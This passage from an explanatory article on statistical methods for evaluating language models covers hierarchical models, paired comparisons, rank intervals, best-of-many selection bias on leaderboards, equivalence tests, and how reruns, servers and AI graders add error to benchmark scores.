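where a is the model's overall ability and b_i is how easy prompt i is. The method assumes that the b_i follow a bell curve and estimates its width from all the trials together. Averaging the chance of success over that curve gives the general score. The evaluator can add further terms for subjects, languages or passages.

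NIST's mixed model for GPQA-Diamond also estimated how hard each question was. Chemistry questions were harder for the 22 models than physics and biology questions. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimated difficulty, which could mean that different things are hard for people and models or that some labels are wrong.

A mixed model can be trusted to narrow the interval only if it describes the data well. The LeetCode results in the previous section show why an evaluator should check this. The language model there passed or failed all five trials on most problems. Such results give little information about how close the underlying chances of passing are to 0 or 1, so the estimates depend on the assumed shape of the curve.

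A hierarchical Bayesian model has the same layers, with priors on the unknown quantities. HiBayES, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, applies this approach to evaluations in which answers belong to questions and questions belong to subject areas. The approach is most useful when the areas are small. Bowyer and colleagues give the example of FrontierMath, a benchmark of about 300 research-level problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. If an AI model fails both problems in a two-problem category, a separate analysis would estimate its accuracy there as 0%. A hierarchical model moves that estimate towards the AI model's average in the other categories, and moves it further when the category has fewer problems.

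In the simulations with grouped questions, a hierarchical Bayesian model was the only method with the right coverage at every size. It had an advantage, though, because Bowyer and colleagues had generated the data from the same model. With only three or four groups, the data provide little information about how much the groups differ, so the interval depends heavily on the prior. An evaluator with so few groups should report the result under at least two reasonable priors.

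### A score of 60% on 92 pairs

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge AI safety research. Each prompt shows two research proposals, and the model must pick the one an experienced researcher preferred. The benchmark has 92 pairs, and guessing would score 50%. The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60%, while the estimate for human researchers is 77%.

The Wilson interval for 60% of 92 runs from about 50% to 69%, so the score alone does not rule out guessing.

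The sample size in the formula is 92, the number of pairs, even though each model judged every pair under four conditions. Baig and colleagues showed the two proposals in both orders, with and without the question that had inspired them, and averaged the results. Treating these as 368 independent judgements would shrink the interval to between 55% and 65% and appear to rule out guessing. The repeats were still useful because reversing the order changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, and averaging over both orders reduces that bias.

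Even the wider interval is probably too narrow. The 92 pairs contain only 50 proposals, some of which appear in up to ten pairs, so a model that overrates one of those can get several pairs wrong at once. The clustered formula above does not apply because every pair belongs to two families, one for each proposal. If the pairs carried as much information as 50 independent ones, the interval would run from 46% to 72%.

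Fable 5's 60% was also the highest score among 19 models, and chance alone could produce a top score that high. If all 19 had guessed independently, the highest score would have been about 60% on average and the lowest about 40%. The actual scores ranged from 41% to 60%. On the other hand, Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer, and it scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. The Wilson interval for that subgroup is 58% to 78%, but the team looked at several subgroups, which made a high score in at least one more likely by chance. Fable 5 may well have some ability to judge proposals, but 92 overlapping pairs are too few to establish whether it does.

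### A behaviour that never occurred

Suppose an evaluator tests for a dangerous behaviour with 10 prompts and 100 trials on each, and never sees it. The standard error over prompts and the width of a bootstrap interval are both zero. Neither is a sensible measure of uncertainty in this case.

The formula for zero occurrences, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), gives a 95% upper limit of 0.3% for 1,000 trials. This limit is correct for the average rate over these ten prompts. Reporting that the model does this in at most 0.3% of cases would be a mistake, because the evaluator has tried only ten situations.

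Suppose instead that a share q of similar prompts elicits the behaviour every time and the rest never do. The chance that ten randomly drawn prompts include none that elicit it is (1 − q)^10, which stays above 5% until q reaches 26%. More than a quarter of similar prompts could therefore elicit the behaviour, which would make the general rate more than 80 times the naive limit. Further trials on the same ten prompts would not lower the 26% limit.

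Spreading the same 1,000 trials over more prompts does lower it:

| Prompts | Trials per prompt | Upper limit, rate on these prompts | Upper limit, share of similar prompts that always elicit the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.3% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The repeats do help to catch prompts that elicit the behaviour only occasionally. A prompt that elicits it in 5% of trials on average would almost certainly do so at least once in 100 trials, but has a 60% chance of not doing so in ten. So the 26% limit also approximately holds for the share of prompts with a rate of 5% or more.

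A hierarchical model does not make up for having too few prompts. When every trial scores zero, the data contain no information about how rates differ between prompts, so the upper limit for new prompts depends on the prior.

### Errors that the interval leaves out

All these intervals measure random variation from sampling prompts and trials. Three other kinds of error can move the score by more than the interval's width, and more data of the same kind does not reduce them.

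A confidence interval does not correct for a biased choice of prompts. In an experiment on SWE-bench Verified, Qiu picked repositories with equal probability although some contain far more tasks than others, and the average score came out 3 to 4 points below the score on all 500 tasks. In TASTE, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals on which a researcher felt strongly confident and had given scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The interval for Fable 5 therefore applies to clear-cut pairs, not to the closer decisions that researchers often face.

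A faulty grader also shifts the score. Suppose a grader accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones. A model with a true accuracy of 20% will then score 27% on average (19 points from right answers and 8 from wrong ones). With 10,000 prompts, the confidence interval would be less than two points wide and would almost certainly exclude the true accuracy of 20%.

An evaluator can correct for bias in automatic grades by having people grade a random sample of the answers. The evaluator adds the average difference between the two sets of grades (human minus automatic) to the automatic score, and widens the interval to allow for the size of the sample. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. It assumes that the human grades are right, and Arawjo's software requires at least 15 of them.

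Finally, the interval applies only to the setup that produced the data. In the previous section, changing only the temperature lowered one coding agent's score by 11 points. Running more trials at the original temperature would not have made the interval account for that drop.

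## Comparing two models or conditions

It is better to compare two scores by computing one confidence interval for their difference, using the difference on each prompt, than by checking whether their separate intervals overlap. People often take an overlap to mean that the difference could be chance, and so miss many real differences.

### Why overlapping intervals do not settle the matter

If two independent scores have the same standard error, their difference can be significant at the 5% level even though their 95% intervals overlap. This happens when the scores are between 2.77 and 3.92 standard errors apart. The intervals overlap until the gap reaches 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 standard errors. The difference is significant from 1.96 × √2 = 2.77, because its standard error is only √2 times that of each score. It is not twice as large because big errors in opposite directions seldom occur together.

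Miller invents two models, Galleon and Dreadnought, which score 65.5% and 63.0% on 5,000 mathematics questions. Their intervals, 64.2% to 66.8% and 61.7% to 64.3%, overlap slightly. Yet the p-value for the difference is about 0.009 if the scores are treated as independent, and about 0.0002 if the calculation accounts for both models answering the same questions.

If two 95% intervals for the general score do not overlap, the difference is significant at the 0.05 level, regardless of how the scores are related.

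### The paired standard error

When two models answer the same prompts, a lucky draw of easy prompts raises both scores and largely cancels out of the difference. The variance of a difference is

Var(s_A − s_B) = Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2 Cov(s_A, s_B)

where s_A and s_B are the two models' scores on a prompt. The covariance is the correlation r between those scores, multiplied by their two standard deviations. Dividing by the number of prompts and taking the square root gives the paired standard error:

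SE(A − B) = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B )

If two models have the same standard error, SE, and their scores on the same prompts have correlation r, the standard error of the difference between their mean scores is SE × √(2(1 − r)). A correlation of 0 gives the unpaired value, 1.41 × SE, and a correlation of 0.5 gives SE.

An evaluator who has the data can subtract one model's average from the other's on each prompt, then apply the formula for the standard error over prompts to the N differences. This avoids having to calculate r. If the prompts come in families, the evaluator can apply the clustered formula to the differences instead.

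The effect can be large. Suppose model A gets 62 of 100 prompts right and model B gets 70, with one trial each. The two intervals, 52.5% to 71.5% and 61% to 79%, are the same in all three rows below, but the evidence is not:

| Only A right | Only B right | Correlation | Standard error of the difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 prompts | 8 prompts | 0.84 | 2.7 points | 0.008 |
| 5 prompts | 13 prompts | 0.61 | 4.2 points | 0.10 |
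| 20 prompts | 28 prompts | −0.06 | 6.9 points | 0.31 |

These p-values come from the sign test, which excludes the prompts on which the models agree. Each p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if either model were equally likely to do better on each remaining prompt.

A reader who has only two published scores and their standard errors cannot make a paired comparison and must use the unpaired formula. That formula usually overstates the uncertainty in the difference, because the same questions tend to be hard for both models. Miller therefore asks developers to publish the differences, the paired standard errors and the correlations.

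### HumanEval with 164 problems

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, works out what pairing is worth on HumanEval. The paper first appeared in December 2025, and Wang has since revised it. For a model that solves half of the 164 problems, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/164), or about 4 points. Two such models, compared without pairing, have a difference with a standard error of about 5.5 points, so a lead has to reach about 11 points to be significant. Pairing and averaging over many trials each help:

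| Method | Standard error of the difference | Lead needed for p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one trial | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over trials | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one trial | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over trials | 1 to 2 points | 2 to 4 points |

The last column shows the smallest observed lead that would count as significant, which is 1.96 standard errors. For an evaluator to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference, that difference must be at least 2.8 standard errors, or about 15 points in the first row and 3 to 6 points in the last.

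Many published comparisons fall between those rows. The Llama 3 report gives unpaired intervals of around ±7 points in one of its tables, so a reader using them needs a lead of about 10 points to call it significant.

### Noise across 100,000 pairs of models

The table's last two rows depend on how similar the two models are, which Wang measured for more than 100,000 pairs of models using millions of graded answers. The method, all-pairs comparison, computes the variance of per-question differences for every pair of models on a benchmark. Where models have answered each question several times, it also splits that variance into between-prompt and within-prompt parts.

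On most benchmarks, the total standard error of a paired difference depended little on which two models Wang compared. It was close to the standard error of a single score:

SE(A − B) ≈ SE(A) = √( s(1 − s)/N )

A rule of thumb for comparing two similar models is to treat a lead of less than two standard errors of one model's score as weak evidence. The rule assumes one trial per question and a correlation of about 0.5 between the two models' results across questions. Readers can apply it to a published lead using only the score and the number of questions. On a 500-question benchmark, a model at 70% has a standard error of about 2 points, so a lead of less than 4 points over a similar model is weak evidence.

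Wang explains the rule by assuming that a model's chance of success varies across questions according to a U-shaped Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, where p is the average score. The model then nearly always solves many questions and nearly always fails many others. For a single score, B and W each equal p(1 − p)/2. If a second model has the same chance of success as the first on each question, the difference between their scores has no between-prompt variance. Its within-prompt variance is 2W, or p(1 − p), which equals the total variance of a single score.

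Real pairs of models do not match this closely, but Wang found that within-prompt noise usually exceeds between-prompt noise in paired comparisons. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with about 1,000 answers from each model to each problem, the between-prompt standard error was typically less than half the within-prompt standard error. It was about a sixth for two versions of a model trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified. At that ratio, averaging over 36 trials would reduce the noise to about a quarter, enough to detect effects a quarter the size.

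The rule gives a standard error that is too small when models score near chance on a multiple-choice test such as MMLU, because their errors are then closer to independent. All the data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the pattern may not hold for blackmail rates or sycophancy. Wang also did not adjust for families of questions.

### Why repetition helps more in a comparison

This finding is consistent with the LeetCode study, where unlimited trials would have narrowed a typical model's interval by only 14%. That figure is for a single score, where most of the variance comes from some problems being harder than others. Pairing removes the variance from difficulty that two models share, but not the trial-to-trial noise, because each model's random draws are independent. Noise therefore makes up a larger share of the remaining variance.

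Suppose two models have the same B and W, and their expected scores have a correlation of c across prompts. The variances of the difference are then 2B(1 − c) between prompts and 2W within them, so the ratio of within-prompt to between-prompt variance rises from W/B to

(W/B)/(1 − c)

For the typical LeetCode model, W/B was about 0.34. With that value and some illustrative correlations, unlimited trials would narrow the interval for the difference as follows:

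| Correlation of expected scores | Narrowing from unlimited trials |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 23% |
| 0.9 | 52% |
| 0.95 | 64% |

Temperature also explains some of the conflict. The LeetCode models ran at 0.3, where answers vary little. Wang found that within-prompt noise tends to be larger than between-prompt noise at temperatures of 0.7 to 1. On the coding benchmark CRUXEval, total noise was about the same at 0.2 and 0.8, but most of it was between prompts at 0.2 and within prompts at 0.8.

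Repeated trials therefore help much more when comparing two similar models on an existing benchmark than when estimating one model's score. If adding a new prompt takes no more effort than running another trial, new prompts are still the better choice, as in the doctor example, which was also a paired comparison.

Subtracting the trial noise from the observed between-prompt variance, as in the pilot calculation, matters more for differences than for single scores because the variance that remains is so small. In Wang's test on MATH500 with five answers per problem, skipping the subtraction made the estimate wrong by about 70%, even with 2,000 problems.

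Averaging over many trials also makes trivial differences statistically significant. If one model has a 60% chance of answering each true/false question correctly and another has 61%, enough trials will make the p-value for the difference as small as the evaluator likes. The average is also not always the right measure. Wang imagines a model A that solves every problem 10% of the time, and a model B that always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the rest. B's average is five times as high. But if a program can check the answers, as with formal proofs, a user can eventually get every problem solved by asking A repeatedly.

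### Ranking several models

A leaderboard lets readers compare every pair of models. Eight models make 28 pairs, and testing each pair at the 0.05 level gives 1.4 false positives on average if the models are equally good.

Holm's correction keeps the chance of any false positive across m tests at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. For 28 pairs, the smallest p-value has to be below about 0.0018 to count as significant.

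The corrected tests can also give each model an interval for its rank. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models significantly better than it, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number significantly worse than it. If two of eight models are significantly better than model C and three are significantly worse, C could rank anywhere from third to fifth. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses the same principle, counting a pair as ordered only if the interval for the difference between the two models excludes zero.

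Rank intervals depend on the unit of analysis as much as p-values do. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) computes them for 15 models on MMLU, using 57 subjects, 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the instructions. With all 570,000 answers per model as separate units, every model had its own rank. With the 57 subjects as units, the intervals overlapped, and three models could have been fourth. With the 100 wordings as units, the models separated again, because changing the wording altered the differences between models much less than changing the subject did. The intervals based on subjects are the relevant ones for a buyer with questions on a new subject.

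Even a clear rank may not matter in practice. When Neuhof and Benjamini counted one model as better only if its lead was significantly larger than 2 points, the rank intervals overlapped for every choice of unit.

*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) audits the author's own ranking of eight model variants. Sarkar had asked each variant several times to list the rules and conditions in a prompt, and ranked the variants by how well their repeated lists agreed. The ranking used at most 22 prompts per model. In the audit, he resampled the prompts 10,000 times, then scored and ranked all the models again on each resample.

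The last-placed model stayed last in 99% of the usable resamples, and the one above it kept its place in 86%. The middle four kept theirs in 27% to 48%, and the top two in 68% each. The table is therefore reliable for identifying the least consistent models but not the most consistent one. These percentages are not the probability that a rank is correct, and a shift of even one place counts as a failure. But the top model was measured on only three prompts, against 22 for the runner-up, and that alone is reason not to call it the most consistent.

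Sarkar's table also shows how an unpaired comparison can mislead. Two versions of MiniMax scored 0.96 and 0.70, but the whole gap came from prompts they did not share. They had only two prompts in common, and both scored a perfect 1.00 on each. Two OpenAI models shared 18 prompts, and on those the larger model was clearly less consistent, at 0.39 against 0.77 (p < 0.005).

Choices in the analysis also changed the ranking. Sarkar had measured some prompts more than once, and two reasonable rules for choosing which measurements to keep gave different results for four of the eight models and different ranks for three. He suggests sorting the models in such a table into three groups (clearly consistent, clearly inconsistent and undetermined), and most of his models belong in the third.

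### Picking the best of several

A developer may test ten versions of a model, or run one version ten times, and publish only the highest score. That score will be too high on average even if nothing distinguishes the ten. If K scores have the same true value and independent, bell-shaped errors with a standard deviation of σ, the highest exceeds the true value by an average of σ times

∫ x × K × φ(x) × Φ(x)^(K−1) dx

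where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ the probability of a value below x. Computing this directly gives:

| Number of scores | Expected gain of the highest |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 σ |
| 5 | 1.16 σ |
| 10 | 1.54 σ |
| 27 | 2.00 σ |
| 50 | 2.25 σ |

Bjarnason and colleagues ran coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, and the agents' scores had a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points from cycle to cycle. Publishing only the best of ten cycles would raise the reported score by about 2.3 points, which is more than many of the improvements that papers on such agents report.

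When different models are tested on the same prompts, only the noise they do not share affects the comparison, so σ is the standard error times √(1 − r), where r is the correlation between the models' scores. If ten models each had a true solve rate of 50% on HumanEval and their scores had a correlation of 0.5, the top score would be about 4 points too high on average.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on two anonymous answers and the votes determine each model's score. Providers could test several variants privately and publish only one. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4 in 2025, and Google had 10 active between January and March. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

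How much this inflated the scores is disputed. A summary in the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, but the main text and appendix give about 50 points from 20. Arena, the organisation that runs the leaderboard, replied that these numbers came from a simulation whose spread the team had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

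The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they are describing different things. With 3,000 votes, chance gives a score a standard deviation of about 6.3 points, so the best of 50 identical variants would score about 14 points too high. Singh and colleagues give 17.7 because they use an approximation, √(2 ln K), that overstates the gain for so few variants. For 27 identical variants, calculating the gain directly gives about 13 points.

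Their larger figures assume that the variants really differ. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, as in one of their examples, the observed scores have a standard deviation of √(20² + 6.3²), or about 21, and the best of 27 will score about 42 points above the average variant. True differences account for 20²/21², or about 91%, of that lead, so the chosen variant is on average 38 points better than the average variant and its score is only about 4 points too high. Arena is right that fresh votes remove this excess. It promised that if a provider tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes after release.

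The comparison between companies is still unfair. A rival that submits one variant can expect the average score of its family, while Meta could get the best score of 27, so a 38-point lead may reflect the number of attempts. The scores also show only that Arena's voters liked the winning variant. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score and limiting each provider to, for example, three variants at a time.

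The team also submitted the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena answered that the intervals overlapped, so the gap was within the expected noise. The gap is consistent with noise, since the interval for the difference runs from about −13 to 47 points. But a provider can exploit noise of this size by submitting a model twice and keeping the better score. The team's second pair was two different variants that scored 1,059 and 1,097. Their intervals also overlap, but p is about 0.03 if the scores are independent, so overlap would have been a poor argument that this gap was noise.

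Benchmark designers can reduce what a developer gains by submitting many variants and keeping the best score if they make the scores less noisy. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* simulates a developer who submits ten variants to a test in which an AI model grades the answers on a five-point scale. With one grader and one wording of the instructions, the best score was 0.26 points too high. Averaging over eight wordings cut this error by 12%, averaging over three graders cut it by 30%, and combining three graders with five wordings cut it by 46%.

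### What one planned test can show

A p-value is still useful when the evaluator chose the comparison before seeing the data and ran the test on per-prompt differences, or on per-family differences if the prompts come in families. A small p-value is then evidence against a zero average difference on prompts of this kind, subject to the assumptions about how the prompts were chosen. It should appear next to the difference and its interval.

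A large p-value from the same test does not show that the models are equal. In the doctor example, the interval runs from −1 to 13 points, which is compatible with no effect and with an effect twice the developer's threshold for retraining the model.

To show that two models, A and B, are practically equal, an evaluator needs an equivalence test. The evaluator chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, and then runs two one-sided tests. One tests the hypothesis that A trails B by at least the margin, and the other tests the hypothesis that A leads B by at least the margin. If both p-values are below 0.05, the evaluator can conclude that the difference lies within the margin. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) explains that this shifts the burden of proof, because the test starts from the assumption that the models differ by at least the margin.

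Checking whether the 90% interval for the difference lies inside the margin gives the same result as running both tests. The interval is 90% because each one-sided test leaves 5% on its own side. In the doctor example, the 90% interval runs from about 0 to 12 points, so the data cannot establish equivalence within 6 points or within 10.

Too little data can leave an ordinary test unable to show a difference and an equivalence test unable to show equivalence. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compared several systems on 635 rules, using an equivalence margin of 5 points. One system passed as equivalent to GPT-5.2. The comparison with Claude Opus 4.6 would have needed a 7-point margin to pass, so the paper reports near-parity instead of a match. Each system produced only one answer per rule, at temperature zero, so the intervals don't include variation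 between repeated answers to the same rule.

The difference between two models or conditions can also be statistically significant but small enough for them to count as equivalent. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, tested whether 12 models' scores in the two languages were equivalent, with a margin of 10 points. All 12 models passed. Four of them also had significantly different scores in the two languages, but the differences were no more than 4.8 points.

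The result depends on the margin, so the evaluator has to justify the margin by what size of difference matters in use. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a 5-point margin to compare eight top models because the next group was 30 to 48 points behind. Choosing the margin after seeing the data makes the test uninformative, since some margin will always be wide enough to pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin that each of its comparisons would pass, but treats it only as a bound on the effects that the data rule out. For one comparison with 33 observations, that bound was 0.43 standard deviations, and the paper calls the result inconclusive.

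Equivalence tests need about as many prompts as ordinary ones. If the true difference is zero, an 80% chance of establishing equivalence takes

N = 8.56 × (B + W/R)/margin²

prompts, where B and W are again the variances of the differences. In the doctor example, a margin of 6 points takes about 240 prompts with five trials per condition, and a margin of 3 points takes about 950.

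## Rerunning the evaluation independently

All the intervals and tests so far take the evaluation's setup as given. To find an error in the setup, such as a lenient grader, an evaluator has to rerun the evaluation with the suspect condition changed.

### What each kind of rerun can expose

| What changes | Errors it can expose | Errors it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Another cycle in the same session | Chance in the trials | Everything the cycles share, including the day, the servers and the grader |
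| Another day | Updates to the model, effects of busy servers | Errors in the grader, the code and the prompts |
| Another provider or software setup | Rounding effects, compressed copies of the model, different default settings | Errors in the grader and the prompts |
| Another grader | One grader's leniency and its mistakes on particular answers | Mistakes that the graders share, such as those caused by a wrong answer key |
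| Another team working from the written protocol | Bugs, unwritten steps, choices that the first team made after seeing the data | Flaws in the protocol itself, including unrepresentative prompts |

Reruns that share a condition also share its error, so averaging them does not remove it. Suppose that a model's score shifts from day to day with a standard deviation of D, and that chance in the trials adds a standard deviation of E per cycle. The average of K cycles then has a standard deviation of

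√(D² + E²/K) if all the cycles run on one day

√((D² + E²)/K) if each cycle runs on a different day

For coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, E was typically 1.5 points. If D were 2 points, running ten cycles on one day would leave an error of about 2.1 points, while spreading the same ten cycles over ten days would reduce it to about 0.8 points.

### More cycles, and the Jais 3 report

Repeated trials in the same session help show how much a model's answers vary. In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026) asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 41 university data-science questions 100 times each. On the hard questions about supervised learning, fully correct and failed answers were almost equally common, so an evaluator could learn very little from a single trial.

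Repeats also show whether a model always fails on the same tasks. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by a Princeton University group that ran each task five times, points out that two agents with the same accuracy can differ in this respect. Developers can fix or avoid a known set of failing tasks, but they can't plan around failures that change from run to run.

*Jais 3* (2026), a November report on six Arabic-language models, ran each model three times on each benchmark, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the software's random draws. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than one point between runs. The least stable benchmark was AA-LCR-Ar, a set of 100 questions about long documents, where the standard deviation averaged 3.1 points and reached 4.2. On benchmarks with thousands of questions, such as ArabicMMLU, the standard deviation averaged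 0.2 points or less.

These standard deviations measure how much scores vary by chance between runs on the same questions. If a model averages 50% over three runs of AA-LCR-Ar, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points between runs, the standard error of that average is 1.8 points as an estimate of its score on these 100 questions, but about 4.3 points as an estimate of its score on questions of this kind in general.

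A standard deviation from three runs is also very imprecise. If the scores follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the observed value to more than six times that value. For the 4.2-point result, the interval is about 2 to 26 points. The low standard deviations on many large benchmarks are convincing together, but any one of them could be due to chance.

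The AI graders in the Jais 3 evaluation always chose their most likely token, so they added almost no random variation. A grader that misread a certain kind of answer would probably have done so in all three runs.

### Another day

Evaluators usually assume that a hosted model performs equally well at all hours. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) tested this in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* by giving GPT-4o the same multiple-choice physics question ten times every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025. They kept the model version, instructions and temperature the same. The question had four statements about batteries and bulbs, and the model earned a quarter of a point for each one it judged correctly. Over 6,930 answers, it averaged 0.632 out of 1, with no overall trend.

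The team then used Fourier analysis, which breaks a series of measurements into repeating waves, and found six significant waves with periods from 8.6 hours to 7.3 days. Together, the waves accounted for 20.3% of the variance in the ten-answer averages and spanned 0.139 points, or about 14% of the scale. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that providers may use methods that need less computation, such as compressed models, when their servers are busy, but they did not test this explanation.

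The published numbers give some reason to doubt that the effect is so large. The analysis tested about 87 frequencies, each at the 5% level, so chance alone would produce about four significant ones. The averages also seem to vary too little for waves of this size. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.260, so averages of ten would have a standard deviation of 0.260/√10, or 0.082, even if the model's performance never changed. The reported strengths of the waves imply that the actual standard deviation of the averages was about 0.083, but waves that strong would have raised it to about 0.089.

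The study also covers only one question and one model. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) reports a smaller test, which ran GPT-4.1 on a single prompt over five days, including a weekend. The model responded faster at the weekend, presumably because fewer people were using it, but its average performance was relatively stable. Five days are too few to rule out a small periodic change in performance. A proper test would need many questions, several providers and, for comparison, a model running on the evaluator's own machines.

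Changes over weeks and months are better documented. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked several OpenAI models for 18 months on one task, predicting an electronic property of materials. GPT-4's prediction error stayed within 9% of its mean, but GPT-4o's deviated by as much as 43%. The paper attributes the larger swings to an update on 20 November 2024, which changed the results within a day. Evaluators should therefore record the exact model version and the dates of the run.

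*Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) tested three models with the same setup on four dates about two weeks apart. The gap between scores at two levels of reasoning effort changed from date to date, mostly because the low-effort scores moved. Comparing a new model's score from today with an old model's score from last month can therefore make such a change look like a difference between the models. The paper collects both scores in each comparison on the same day, so that a change in the service affects both.

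For a single score, Tschisgale and Wulff recommend spacing the trials evenly over a full week. This is sensible even if the rhythms they found turn out to be noise, because it requires no extra trials.

### Another server, at temperature zero

Answers can differ from run to run even at temperature zero (see the first section). This happens mainly because servers process requests in batches of varying size, which changes the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers.

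The order in which a machine adds numbers can change the total. Suppose it keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. According to *LLM-42* (2026), such small discrepancies accumulate through the model's layers and from token to token, until one of them changes a word.

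Setting a random seed doesn't prevent this because, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, the seed controls the random draws but not the order of the sums. The size of the effect depends heavily on the number format. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changing the batch size on a set of mathematics problems moved the top token's probability roughly six to seven times as much in the common BF16 format as in FP16, which keeps more digits.

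Such a discrepancy does not always change a token, and replacing "the" with "that" may not make a right answer wrong. But *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy at temperature zero varied by double-digit percentages between runs of the same tests.

Rounding also matters above temperature zero. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding barely affected tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but significantly affected those between 0.2 and 0.8. The effect was similar in size across models, so the paper concludes that rounding is unlikely to explain why one model scores higher than another.

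According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), serving software has begun to adopt routines that give the same result regardless of batch size. These make a run repeatable, which helps when tracing a bug, but identical answers from a rerun then confirm only that the software is repeatable. To learn whether the score depends on the setup, the evaluator has to change the hardware, the provider or the implementation of the benchmark. For example, three widely used implementations of the knowledge test MMLU format the questions differently and rank the same models differently.

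### Another grader

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, by Solomon Messing, measures how much a score depends on the grader, using a method Messing calls Total Evaluation Error. In one experiment, four models answered 36 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Messing dropped three refusals, and AI graders labeled the remaining 141 answers as safe or unsafe.

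In a fully crossed design, each of three graders judged every answer eight times under each combination of five wordings of the grading instructions and three temperatures. This produced 50,760 judgements, of which 94% were "safe".

A crossed design can separate differences in graders' overall leniency from disagreement about particular answers, which can occur even when graders pass the same share in total. With a single grader, the two can't be distinguished. Disagreement about particular answers made up 43.9% of the variance, chance variation in repeated judgements about 28%, and lasting differences between answers about 18%. The wording of the instructions and the temperature each contributed less than 5%.

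The exact share is less certain than the general finding. It ranged from 33% to 45% when Messing left out one grader at a time, and rose to 87% when he measured variance on the log-odds scale. In a further check, it was 60.6% with three of the strongest commercial models as graders, compared with 23.8% for the original three, so weak graders were probably not the cause of the disagreement.

### Generalizability theory

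The method comes from generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for psychological tests. The theory treats a score as one draw from all the scores that other acceptable questions, raters and occasions would have given. Researchers first run a study that crosses these conditions to estimate how much variance each contributes, then use the estimates to predict the error of other designs.

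With N prompts, M graders, V wordings of the instructions and R repeats, and leaving out some smaller terms, the variance of the average score is

B/N + D/(NM) + W/(NMVR) + G/M + P/V

B and W are again the variances between and within prompts. D is now the variance from graders' disagreements about particular answers, G is the variance in their overall leniency, and P is the variance from the wording.

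Adding prompts shrinks the first three terms but not the last two. The disagreements that dominated the safety test therefore average out over more answers, but if the only grader is too lenient overall, more answers won't correct that bias.

The usual confidence interval leaves out G and P, so it can become less trustworthy as the evaluator adds prompts. In Messing's simulations, each evaluation used one randomly chosen wording, temperature and grader. The 95% intervals contained the true value 45% of the time with 20 prompts, but only 5% of the time with 2,000.

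The variances in the simulation explain this collapse. The choice of wording, temperature and grader shifted the score by a standard deviation of about 0.23. With 20 prompts, the interval extended 0.15 either side of the score. With 2,000, it extended only 0.015, so it nearly always missed. Averaging over three wordings raised coverage to about 52%, adding three graders raised it to about 84%, and adding three temperatures brought it to the intended level.

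Messing rescaled the variances in this simulation to make each effect visible, so the 5% is not an estimate for real evaluations. In the real data, the usual interval contained the target 80% of the time in the safety test, 49% when the graders rated on a five-point scale how conservative answers were, and 93% on MMLU, which has an answer key and needs no AI grader. The target in the two graded tests was the average over all the conditions in the study, not a score known to be correct.

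For the safety test, the formula predicts that using one grader instead of three would roughly double the variance. Moving from one grader and one wording to three of each would cut the standard error by 49% but require nine times as many judgements. Going up to five wordings and eight repeats would require 120 times as many judgements as the starting design and cut the standard error by only another 3%.

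When the same grader scores two models under the same instructions, its overall leniency raises both scores and cancels out of the comparison. A second grader is still worthwhile because the first may favor one model's style, which would bias the difference between the scores.

### The limits of three graders

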